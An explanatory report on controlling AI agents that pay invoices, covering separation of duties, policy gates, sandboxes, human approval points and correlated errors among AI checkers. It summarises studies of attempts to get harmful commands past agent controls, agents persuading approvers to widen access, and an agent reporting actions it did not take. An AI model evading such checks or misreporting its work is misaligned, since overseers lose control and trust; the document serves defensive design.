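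In October 2026 NIST followed this with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, a company should be able to trace every agent back to whoever launched it and keep the agent's access minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. It should keep what an agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try, and record the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter. People should become involved when the stakes rise. NIST concedes that current standards and products do not yet meet every principle, and it plans to build working examples with commercial technology.

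NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October it joined the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in publishing practices for handling agents that go beyond their instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend least privilege, single-use infrastructure and a strict list of permitted network addresses. They tell organisations to design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit set-up mistakes. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test agents, but companies that use agents can apply them too.

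This advice covers most of the technical parts of the invoice firm's design, but the firm would still have to decide which duties conflict, as under AC-5. NIST's January 2026 plan includes a volume of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, and it expects the series to be finished in 2027 (NIST, 2026).

### Who may hold which duty

The firm can set out its decision in a table with a row for each worker or program and a column for each of the four duties. Each cell is marked "holds" for the duty that the worker or program has, "forbidden" for a duty it must not also have, or "conditional" for one it could have if other software enforced a further check.

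| Party | Edit bank details | Match invoices | Approve payments | Release money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-records clerk | Holds | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Matching agent | Forbidden | Holds | Forbidden | Conditional |
| Finance manager | Forbidden | Forbidden | Holds | Conditional |
| Payment program (the executor) | Forbidden | Conditional | Conditional | Holds |

Editing bank details conflicts with all three other duties. A party that can also release payments can divert a genuine one, and a party that can also approve payments can approve one to an account it has just entered. Editing conflicts with matching because whoever matches an invoice can notice that its account number differs from the one in the supplier file, and this check is useless if the same party has just changed the file.

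Matching and approval also need to be separate, since a party that did both could pass a fictitious bill. The matching agent could release payments if the bank's software refused any that the manager had not approved, or the manager could release them if the software refused any that the agent had not matched. The firm avoids depending on these checks by leaving release to a payment program that makes no choices of its own.

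The table also helps the firm decide what to do when an agent would be useful for a forbidden duty. For example, an agent could read suppliers' letters about new bank accounts and draft the changes. Thakker, writing about agents that change a company's computer systems, recommends separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. The invoice firm could do the same by having the agent draft the new account number and the clerk telephone the supplier, on a number already in the file, before entering it.

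### When two platforms hide a conflict

The table is easy to enforce if all four duties are in one system. But suppose the firm keeps supplier records on one platform and payments on another, which copies the supplier records every night. An agent that answers suppliers' emails has the "update supplier contacts" role on the first platform. Later the firm asks it to handle complaints about late payment and gives it the "resend failed payments" role on the second.

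Each platform's administrator sees a limited role with a harmless name. But the contact record includes the supplier's bank account, and resending a payment releases money to whatever account is in the record, so the agent can both edit bank details and release money. It could pay the wrong account after misreading an email, and both platforms would show it acting within its permissions.

To find the conflict, the firm has to collect an agent's permissions from every platform and translate them into duties. If $D_i(a)$ is the set of duties that agent $a$ can perform on platform $i$, then its full set is

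$$D(a) = D_1(a) \cup D_2(a) \cup \dots \cup D_n(a)$$

and the firm has a problem whenever $D(a)$ contains a forbidden pair, even if no single $D_i(a)$ does. The email agent has one duty on each platform and a forbidden pair overall. Taking the union is easy. The translation is harder, because somebody has to know that "resend failed payments" means "release money".

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of the same difficulty. To save time, a team gives a purchasing agent an existing account with broad permissions. The agent changes suppliers' bank details during a routine for correcting data, and the finance system approves the changes automatically. Nobody decided to let the agent redirect payments, but the reused account allowed it to.

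Even a complete list for each agent can miss a conflict that arises between agents. In Acciarri and Sullivan's commission example, each agent's list would have looked fine because the conflict lay in the sequence of the agents' actions. Acciarri and Sullivan advise companies to assess the combined actions of all the agents in a transaction and to give each transaction an identifier that follows it across platforms. They also recommend auditing the software that passes work between agents and keeping a full inventory of agents, including any that business staff have built without telling the IT department.

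If the invoice firm's email agent can instruct another agent to resend a payment, the firm should count the two agents as one party in its table.

### Jing's test of the design

In a study dated September 2026, Jing built a system of this kind and attacked it. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate checks it against rules, an executor carries out whatever the gate permits, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log. The tests cover computer operations such as deleting files, but not payments. The 313 cases consist of 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a harmful command past the checks, 31 cases of tampering with approvals or reusing them, and 32 cases in which part of the control system is broken.

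Jing first relied on an instruction alone, telling three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted the dangerous operation in 349 of 447 readable answers (78.1%).

Jing's scoring counts a request for confirmation as permission, because it assumes that no person is there to answer and that the agent in effect grants its own request. A model that asked for approval as instructed would therefore count as having permitted the operation. The 78.1% is better read as the share of cases in which the model's answer would not by itself have stopped the operation, not as the share in which the model failed to ask.

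There is still evidence that the instruction failed in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never refused anything. Across all cases, including legitimate ones, it went ahead 67.3% of the time and asked for confirmation the other 32.7%. Even if it went ahead every time in the other three groups, it must have gone ahead without asking in at least about 45% of its answers on dangerous operations and attempts to get past the checks. Although Jing set the models' randomness to the minimum, repeated answers to the same case also agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

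Jing then measured how much the outside controls helped, using the 117 runnable attempts to get past the checks. The scoring again counted a request for human approval as permission.

| Controls in place | Harmful commands that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| A simple gate that reads the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| The full design, without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
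| The full design, with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The gate and its supporting software accounted for most of the reduction in harmful commands, but they still let through 30.8%. Adding the sandbox cut that to 7.7%. Jing stresses this because a reader could easily credit the policy rules with protection that came from the operating system. In this test, a company that bought a gate but left out the sandbox would have let through about four times as many harmful commands.

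The figures in the last row come partly from a model of the sandbox's behavior, because Jing did not run every case in the finished system. As a partial check, Jing re-ran 94 commands in the real sandbox and got 66 usable results, in which five harmful commands (7.6%) took effect. That is close to the rate in the last row, but the agreement is weaker than it looks, because the model had predicted five successes among the 94 commands and none of them was among the five that occurred. For the 66 usable cases alone, it had predicted a rate of only 3.0%.

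Better evidence comes from running the same commands with the real sandbox on and then off. In 88 valid comparisons, 45 commands ran only with the sandbox off, and none ran only with it on. The exact percentage is uncertain, but the sandbox clearly made a large difference.

However, the sandbox refused six of the 54 legitimate tasks. At that rate, staff at the invoice firm would have to sort out about 44 good invoices a day, which would take about an hour and a half at two minutes each. The gate had allowed all six tasks, but the sandbox had a different list of places where the agent could write. A company could avoid some of these refusals by making the two lists agree. With only 54 tasks, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5% and 22%.

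The study is a single-author preprint by Jing, an independent researcher who tested a system of their own design on one Windows computer. It does not cover agents that work together against the controls. A payment request has a few fixed fields, so a gate for payments may have less to misread than one for computer commands, but the study's percentages may not apply to payments. The comparison between controls is more useful than any one figure.

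The study also gives a reason to test the controls themselves. Jing's control software had four faults that reviewing the design didn't reveal, and Jing found them only by running the attacks. One fault made the system refuse requests it should have considered, so it looked stricter when part of it had stopped working. Similarly, if a gate at the invoice firm blocked every payment to foreign suppliers, the security team might think it was working well for weeks before anyone realised it was broken.

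### Keeping authorship and authority apart

Agents increasingly write programs to help with their own work, which creates another way around a limit. If the matching agent cannot release money but can write and run any program, the firm has to be sure that those programs cannot release money either.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from researchers at Amazon that applies separation of duties to this problem. Whoever can author an action may not also authorise it. An agent may build a program, but it needs a separate grant of permission to run it. It can pass permissions to agents it creates, but it cannot grant any to itself. A second rule bars any process that can read private data from sending data out. At the invoice firm, a program that reads suppliers' bank details would have no connection to the internet.

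L3M enforces the limits with tokens. When an agent starts, the system creates a token for each of the agent's permissions, such as access to one folder. A tool cannot perform any operation that touches files, the network or another program without the right token. Agents can add small tools of their own, but these tools get no permissions beyond the agent's own. A hidden instruction in an invoice might therefore lead the agent to request a different operation, but it would not give the agent any new permissions.

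The researchers wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about the code. They proved, for example, that an agent never starts with more permissions than the agent that created it. A proof is stronger evidence than a test, which covers only the cases somebody thought to try, but each proof covers a particular property and depends on stated assumptions. Eisenach and colleagues rely on the process that builds the software, not on a proof, to ensure that nobody can forge a token. A proof also cannot show that the original permissions were sensible. If someone at the invoice firm gave an agent permission both to edit bank details and to release money, L3M could enforce those permissions perfectly and the firm would still be open to fraud.

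### What a technical limit cannot judge

The strongest objection to relying on outside limits is that an agent can do harm with access it needs. Thakker told Help Net Security that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy will stop a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. The matching agent must be able to match invoices, so it can also match them wrongly. A reader of NIST's blog similarly complained that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there.

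A gate can catch some of these errors by checking the agent's work against other records, but only where the firm has written a rule and keeps a reliable record to compare. Suppose a supplier delivers 60 chairs but bills for the 100 that the firm ordered. The invoice matches the order, the bank account has not changed, and the amount is within the limit, so the payment passes every rule. The rules miss the error because the firm's records agree with each other but not with what arrived, a limitation that Clark and Wilson identified.

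The firm could add a rule that no payment goes out until the warehouse confirms how many chairs arrived. The gate would then catch the error, because someone who saw the delivery would have supplied the missing fact. The rule would not help with a bill for legal advice, because nothing arrives at a warehouse and somebody has to judge whether the work was worth the money.

Fixed rules can also block unusual but legitimate requests. A supplier whose bank has failed may need payment to a new account the same day, and a gate that always refuses such payments would harm an innocent business. The usual answer is to escalate these cases to a person. Jing notes that an agent can then get around the technical limits by persuading that person to grant wider access. The agent in Jing's sandbox asked for wider access once, and with nobody available to approve the request, the sandbox refused it. Jing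 did not test what happens when a person is available to answer.

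## The view that a person must decide before each commitment

The invoice firm's policy gate can pass a payment to a person when its rules do not settle the matter. Some people think a named person should decide before every commitment, including payments that break no rule. The agent could still read invoices, match them and draft payments without asking anyone.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, is an early statement of this view. They argued that some decisions are too important to leave to an agent if there is even a small chance of a mistake. Their example is a large, irreversible financial transaction, which a person should authorise in advance. If people will review an action only afterwards, it should be easier to undo.

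"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" describes an assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake but buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. If the user had given the assistant permission to make purchases, a rule about permissions would not have prevented this, but asking the user to confirm the purchase first probably would have.

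### The case for a named person

A person may know things that the agent does not. The finance manager may have heard this morning that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, or that the director who ordered some legal advice thought it was useless. The firm could put some of this in its records, where the gate could use it, but people learn a lot that nobody writes down. This argument depends on the reviewer having such knowledge, and a manager who sees only the agent's summary of the invoice knows less than the agent does.

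A person can also have the authority to accept a loss. Suppose a supplier bills £900 more than the agreed price because steel has become more expensive, and threatens to stop deliveries if the firm does not pay. More information might not settle whether to pay, because the firm has to choose between overpaying and risking a shortage. An agent can estimate the risks, but the firm's owners have given only certain managers the right to make such choices with the owners' money.

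Shavit and colleagues want at least one "human entity", which can be a company, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. Naming an individual inside the company goes further than they propose. They also warn that blame can fall on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the harm, so an individual approver needs the power to refuse a commitment.

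The third argument is that approvals leave better evidence. If an auditor or a bank asks about a bad payment, an approval record shows that the manager agreed to it, whereas a log of the agent's permissions shows only that the agent was allowed to make payments.

Official guidance supports part of the view. On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice, "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services", according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. This is narrower than requiring approval for every commitment, since a small payment can be hard to recover but have little impact.

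Whether people can keep up with approvals depends on how often agents do something irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 actions that customers' agents took using its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the 0.8% figure is right, someone who approved only the irreversible actions would review about one action in 125.

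The figures come from one company, and Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the actions. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where agents read and edit many files before doing anything permanent. An agent that pays invoices may also take dozens of steps on each, but every invoice ends in a payment, so the manager would still have 400 decisions a day.

### Where to put the stopping points

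A firm can decide where work should stop by looking at five features of an action.

| Feature | Weaker case for a stop | Stronger case for a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Drafting a payment | Releasing the money |
| Amount | A routine bill for stationery | A deposit on a new building |
| Novelty | Paying a supplier's usual account | Paying an account that changed last week |
| Data sensitivity | Reading one invoice | Sending all suppliers' bank details to a contractor |
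| Effect on outsiders | Sorting the firm's own queue | Telling a supplier that the firm will not pay |

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026. The framework suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users could also set their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount. IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible, along with making payments and permanently deleting data, so a firm that requires approval only for payments could overlook an agent that emails suppliers.

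Reversibility depends partly on how the firm arranges its work. Deleting a file is much less serious if there is a backup. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends stricter approval, a simulation or execution in stages when a company cannot guarantee that it can reverse an action. To pay in stages, the invoice firm could send £1 to a supplier's new account, then call the supplier on a number already on file to check that it arrived before sending the rest.

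The stop should also come before the first irreversible step in a series. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that someone shuts down after it has sent two of five meeting invitations. Two people now expect a meeting that may not happen. Likewise, if the invoice firm must pay a deposit, a customs charge and a final balance to receive one machine, the manager should decide before the deposit, because refusing the final balance might leave the firm without the machine or the money it has already paid.

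Companies need to consider effects on outsiders separately, because a mistake may harm outsiders without harming the company. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, has people make the decisions at shortlisting and final selection. If an agent wrongly rejects a good applicant, that person loses a chance at a job and the employer may never find out. A firm that considered only its own losses would put too few stopping points in such a process.

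Some companies combine these features into a score. *Beyond the Black Box* (Thatikonda, 2026), an article for software developers, gives an example in which ordinary software adds up points for each action and uses the total to choose a reviewer. Internal data adds 10 points and personal data adds 45. Writing to a record adds 15, granting someone access adds 50, and a transfer of $10,000 or more adds 20. An action that scores under 20 goes ahead automatically. One with a higher score goes to a colleague, one with a still higher score goes to the security team, and one that scores 75 or above goes to legal and compliance staff.

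Under this scheme, an agent that changed a record containing personal data would score 60 and need the security team's approval. But the example assigns no points to deletion, so deleting an internal record would score only 10 and go ahead without review. According to the article, irreversible operations should raise the score. A company could avoid such gaps by requiring review for every irreversible action, whatever its score. Thatikonda already has a fixed rule of this kind for changes to certain sensitive government data.

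### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule of thumb compares the loss that a review can be expected to prevent with the cost of the review. A stop pays when

$$d \times p \times L > c$$

where $d$ is the chance that the reviewer catches an error if there is one, $p$ is the chance that the action contains an error, $L$ is the loss if the error goes through, and $c$ is the cost of the review. Researchers have long used expected values to decide when software should act or offer help, notably Eric Horvitz in his work on single decisions.

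Some of the invoice firm's suppliers bill in dollars. Suppose that one in 200 of their invoices leads to a bad payment ($p = 0.005$), that the manager catches 60% of these errors ($d = 0.6$), and that each review costs \$4, including the interruption to her other work. These figures are invented. For a \$200 invoice, the expected saving is

$$0.6 \times 0.005 \times \$200 = \$0.60$$

which is less than \$4, so the firm should not stop for it. For a \$48,000 payment to bank details that have just changed, the saving is

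$$0.6 \times 0.005 \times \$48{,}000 = \$144$$

and the firm should stop. The break-even point is about \$1,333. The second calculation is cautious, because a payment to changed details is probably riskier than an average one.

The firm does not need exact figures for either decision. Stopping the \$48,000 payment would pay for itself even if the manager caught only one error in 50. Stopping the \$200 invoice would be worthwhile only if more than 3% of such invoices went wrong, which is over six times the assumed rate. The estimates matter mostly for payments around \$1,000 or \$2,000. The firm could start with a guess and adjust it after checking samples for a few months.

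The rule also helps determine how much effort to put into a review. If phoning the supplier raises the chance of catching an error in the \$48,000 payment from 60% to 90%, the call saves another \$72 on average. Giving that payment only the two minutes that every other invoice gets would save less in staff time than it would lose in missed errors.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each payment separately, but an agent can make the same error many times. Suppose it misreads a new invoice layout and overpays 300 bills by \$200 each. Reviewing any one of these bills seems to save 60 cents, but a manager who catches the error on the first one can prevent nearly \$60,000 in losses. The firm should therefore check some small payments too, especially after a supplier changes its layout or a vendor updates the model.

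Fraud is another problem, because a fraudster who learns that the firm reviews payments above \$1,333 can replace one false \$48,000 bill with 40 bills for \$1,200 each. The firm can make this harder by adding up recent payments to each account and by reviewing a few small payments at random, so that no amount is certain to escape review.

Expected values also don't distinguish losses a firm can survive from losses that would ruin it. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing \$10 million has the same expected cost as losing \$10,000 for certain, but a firm with \$5 million in the bank could survive only the second loss. Barings lost more than its entire capital. A firm may reasonably require a stop before any action that could ruin it, whatever the action's expected value.

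Other drawbacks are harder to measure in money. A reviewer may refuse a legitimate payment, and a delay may annoy a supplier. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the number of reviews rises, since a tired or bored manager checks less carefully. If so, adding a stop for small invoices makes the existing stop for large ones less effective.

### Approving many actions at once

The rule conflicts with the strict form of the view because it would let the \$200 payment go out without anyone considering it individually. A person can stay in charge by approving a group of actions in advance, within tight limits.

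Terminal 3, a data privacy company in another of IMDA's case studies, does this with its own payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director gives the payroll agent a digitally signed authorisation. It specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expense claims are eligible, and the maximum final bank transfer, which is total base salary plus a margin. A protected area of the computer's hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks anything outside them.

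Salaries are predictable, so Terminal 3 can set its ceiling close to the correct total. The invoice firm's bills vary more from month to month, so a ceiling high enough for a busy month would leave room for false bills in a quiet one. The firm could instead approve smaller groups of payments, such as those under \$500 to existing suppliers whose accounts have not changed for a year.

Approvals can also last too long. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs no approval to read files. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can last for a whole project. This spares programmers repeated questions, but someone who approves a command once has not considered what it will do each time it runs later. CodeBuddy reduces this risk by asking again if a later command looks suspicious, but this works only if the software detects the danger.

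### Checking long tasks partway through

A single stop before a commitment can waste a lot of work if the agent made its mistake near the beginning. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when a person should check a task with many steps. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including copying scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and emailing it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the work themselves than check every step.

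The participants usually followed the same cycle. They checked whether the final result looked right. If it did not, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the problem, corrected the first mistake, and waited while the agent redid everything after it. In five of the 40 trials, they missed an error.

The most common error was a difference between what the agent reported and what it had done. In a hotel booking, for example, the agent reported clicking on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A reviewer who read only the agent's list of actions would have approved the wrong date.

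Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a model that chooses when to ask the user. It assumes that each step has some chance of being correct and that one mistake spoils every step after it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps correctly only about 35% of the time. If the user has verified everything up to step $i$ and will next check at step $j$, the expected time needed to finish is, in simplified form,

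$$T_{i,j} = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{\text{ok}}\,T^{*}_{j} + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m\left(t_{\text{repair},m} + T^{*}_{m-1}\right)$$

The first term is the time the user takes to check step $j$. The second applies when everything so far is correct, which has probability $P_{\text{ok}}$. The sum applies when something is wrong. $P_m$ is the probability that the first mistake was at step $m$, and $t_{\text{repair},m}$ is the time to diagnose it, correct it and redo the work. $T^*$ is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. The program starts at the end of the task and works backwards, finding the best next check from each step.

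The model places more checks when the agent is unreliable and fewer when checking is slow. In a simulated task of 16 steps, it placed a check after nearly every step if the agent was right 70% of the time or less, and only at the end if the agent was right 99% of the time.

The researchers tested the model on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task twice, once with the model's checks and once with only a final check. The researchers planted an error in most trials. The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

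The extra checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. For invoices, this suggests checking early that the agent has identified the right supplier and order, because later work depends on both.

The test compared the model only with checking at the end, so it doesn't show that people would do worse with evenly spaced checks. In a separate simulation, placing checks where the model suggested was only slightly faster than placing the same number at random, so most of the benefit may come from choosing a sensible number. The accuracy figures also reflect older agents, and more reliable ones would need fewer checks.

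A greater limitation for companies is that the model counts only time. It assumes that the agent can always go back and redo its work, but the agent cannot do so once it has sent a payment. For a very accurate agent, the model might schedule the only check after the payment. Zhou and colleagues leave compulsory checks for high-stakes actions to future research. For now, a firm could use a schedule like theirs for preparing a payment and add a fixed stop before releasing it.

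### What the reviewer needs

A stop achieves little if the reviewer cannot make a real decision. According to the article in Infosecurity Magazine, she needs enough context, suitable authority and a realistic chance to stop the action. So her employer has to give her time and accept that she will sometimes refuse. If her bonus depends on clearing the queue by five o'clock, she has a good reason to approve the last requests without reviewing them properly.

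The person deciding also has to understand the work. IMDA warns that people who use agents to write software may lack the expertise to judge whether the code is sound. X0PA trains recruiters to recognise situations that its agents handle badly, such as applicants with unusual careers. At the invoice firm, the finance manager may be the right person to approve a payment to a new account, but a lawyer should probably judge a bill for legal advice.

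IMDA recommends short, clear requests that explain the risk, instead of long logs. Its framework also lets a reviewer approve or reject a simple action, edit a complicated plan before it goes ahead, or give written reasons for a high-risk decision. Having to write a reason may usefully slow the reviewer down, though people can learn to paste in the same sentence every time.

Editing creates a problem for separation of duties, because if the manager changes the account number in a draft payment and then approves it, she is both maker and checker. The firm should send the edited payment back through the policy gate and have someone else approve it. Rejection is simpler, but the agent should not be able to keep resubmitting a rejected payment to different reviewers until one accepts it.

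To find reviewers who approve everything, IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an action and how long they take. But a low rejection rate can also mean that there were few errors to catch. With the invented figures above, a manager who caught 60% of errors would reject only three payments in 1,000. If she reviewed ten a day, she would go more than six weeks between rejections on average, and in between her record would look the same as that of someone who approved every payment without reading it. Her response times would be more informative, since three seconds is too short to compare an invoice with an order.

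### Second approvals, proof and silence

Large payments may justify a second approver. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. The second person adds 24 percentage points, which is worth the \$4 cost of a review for payments above about \$3,333. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the second person may see the first signature and assume the checking is done. The firm should have each person check the evidence separately. A second approver also protects the firm against a dishonest manager, which the calculation ignores.

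The firm should be able to prove who approved each commitment. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* argues that codes sent by text message and approval requests sent to a phone are too easy to intercept. For example, a criminal can persuade a phone company to transfer someone's number to a new SIM card. The article recommends a hardware key, a small device that the approver must touch to produce a digital signature tied to that request.

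A product manager at Yubico, which sells such keys, wrote the article, but its distinction between the methods is sound. If the manager's phone shows only "Approve?", her answer could apply to any payment. A signature tied to the request can cover the payee, the account and the amount. It shows that someone with her key approved those details, but not that she read them. It also does not by itself make the bank's software follow them.

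Finally, the firm has to decide what happens when no reviewer responds. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default if the human supervisors are unreachable. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents should periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them, so that forgotten agents do not keep running.

Refusing to pay a supplier's invoice is usually safe because the invoice can wait a day. Refusal is riskier for wages or an urgent payment that keeps a factory's electricity on. If the manager doesn't answer a payment request, the invoice firm should therefore hold the payment instead of cancelling it, and alert a deputy who has her own key and the same authority.

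## The view that several workers should check one another

Having a second person approve every payment would double the time the invoice firm spends on checking. An AI agent can repeat the matching on all 400 invoices much more cheaply, so some people would rely mainly on several workers, human and AI, checking one another. How much this helps depends on how often the workers make the same mistakes.

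### Ways to arrange the checking

The simplest arrangement is for a second model to review the first one's output. Another opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine suggests doing this before anything reaches a person, who can then concentrate on decisions that need judgement. At the invoice firm, a reviewing agent would read each draft payment and accept or reject it. This is inexpensive, but the reviewer starts from an existing answer.

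Two workers can instead do the same task separately. Ordinary software compares their answers, and a person handles the differences. The workers can be two AI agents, or a human and an agent. Having a clerk and an agent match the same invoices costs more than using two agents, but the clerk probably makes different mistakes from a language model.

A company can also give each agent a specialised role, so that one prepares a transaction, another reviews it and a third posts it to the accounts. Microsoft's guidance for companies, which Jing cites, gives the example of financial firms where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The Infosecurity Magazine piece proposes that separate agents assess an action's business context, feasibility and risk before another drafts a recommendation. Specialisation limits what each agent can reach, but it is a weak cross-check by itself,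 because no other agent is looking for what the risk agent misses.

### One invoice, two workers

Suppose a firm receives invoice 2217, for 60 chairs at a total of £4,800. The firm sends it to two agents that run on models from different vendors. Each agent opens the original invoice, finds the purchase order itself and enters the supplier, order number, quantity, price and bank account on its own copy of a form. Neither agent can see the other's copy.

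The account number on the invoice ends in 4471, but the one in the supplier file ends in 4417. The first agent misreads the invoice and records 4417 on its form, while the second records 4471. Because the forms differ, the software stops the payment and shows a clerk both forms beside the original invoice. She calls the supplier on a number already on file and learns whether someone made a typing error or forged the invoice. She does not have to read the invoices on which the two forms agree.

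An error gets through this comparison only if both agents make the same mistake. If one misreads the account number and the other misreads the quantity, the forms still differ. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects a draft gives less protection, because every error the reviewer misses goes through.

The two agents also need separate evidence. If both read text that the same scanning program extracted from the invoice, and that program misread 71 as 17, their forms would match and both would be wrong.

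### The mathematics of shared misses

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 10% of the errors the first missed, so 1% of all errors get past both.

If the checkers always miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and 10% get past both. This is 9 percentage points more than under independence, and it is the largest excess possible for two checkers with this miss rate. The correlation between their misses is the fraction of this largest excess that actually occurs. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the 9 points is added to the original 1%:

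$$0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$$

So 5.5% of errors get past both checkers. In general, if each checker misses a share $q$ of errors and the correlation is $\rho$, both miss

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

Put another way, once the first checker has missed an error, the second misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%.

Shared mistakes can also make a cross-check look better than it is. Suppose two agents decide whether each of 400 invoices a day is payable, each agent is wrong on 10% of them, and a clerk reviews the invoices on which they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of invoices, so the clerk reviews 72 a day. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only 9%, or 36 invoices. A firm with the correlated pair has fewer invoices to review and might conclude that its agents are more reliable, even though the cross-check misses more of their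 mistakes. To detect those mistakes, the firm has to check a sample of the invoices on which the agents agree.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

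Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65. Fit is a matter of opinion, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human raters. In a simulation, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but the simulation shows that a twentieth opinion may add little.

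Newer models still tend to make the same errors as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Buying a second model from another vendor may not help much, since leading models from different companies shared errors about as strongly as three of Google's Gemini models did.

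Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine somewhat older models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of "effective" votes with a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

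where $k$ is the number of judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the figure above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. The comparable figure for the human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset, though a test that defines the right answer by human majority may favour humans.

The table applies some of these correlations to two checkers who each miss 10% of errors. The values in the last column are calculated; neither study measured them.

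| Models compared | Average correlation of errors | Errors that both checkers would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model with a small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 2.9% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |

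An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run. The first row suggests pairing a leading model with a small one, but the small models in this test were wrong about a third of the time. For checkers with different error rates $q_1$ and $q_2$, both are wrong on

$$q_1 q_2 + \rho\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}$$

Suppose the models judged invoices as well as they judged responses in this test. Two leading models, each wrong 8% of the time, would both be wrong on about 19 of the day's 400 invoices and disagree on 26. A leading model and a small one that is wrong 34% of the time would both be wrong on about 14 but disagree on 139. Using the small model instead of a second leading one would therefore prevent about five shared errors a day, but the clerk would spend nearly four more hours on disagreements. The extra time might be worthwhile for large payments but probably not for small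 purchases such as stationery.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of forecasting, found an even higher average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. None of these studies measured invoice matching, where the answer is often printed on a document and a good model should make few mistakes. The correlation for invoices could be lower or higher, and a firm can only learn it by testing its own agents on invoices with known errors.

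### Voting and disagreement

Companies sometimes ask several models and accept the majority's answer, which can be less accurate than asking only the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On one of Kohli's datasets, the nine-model panel scored 77.7%, while its best member scored 84.2%. Weaker models can outvote a stronger one, and they often give the same wrong answer.

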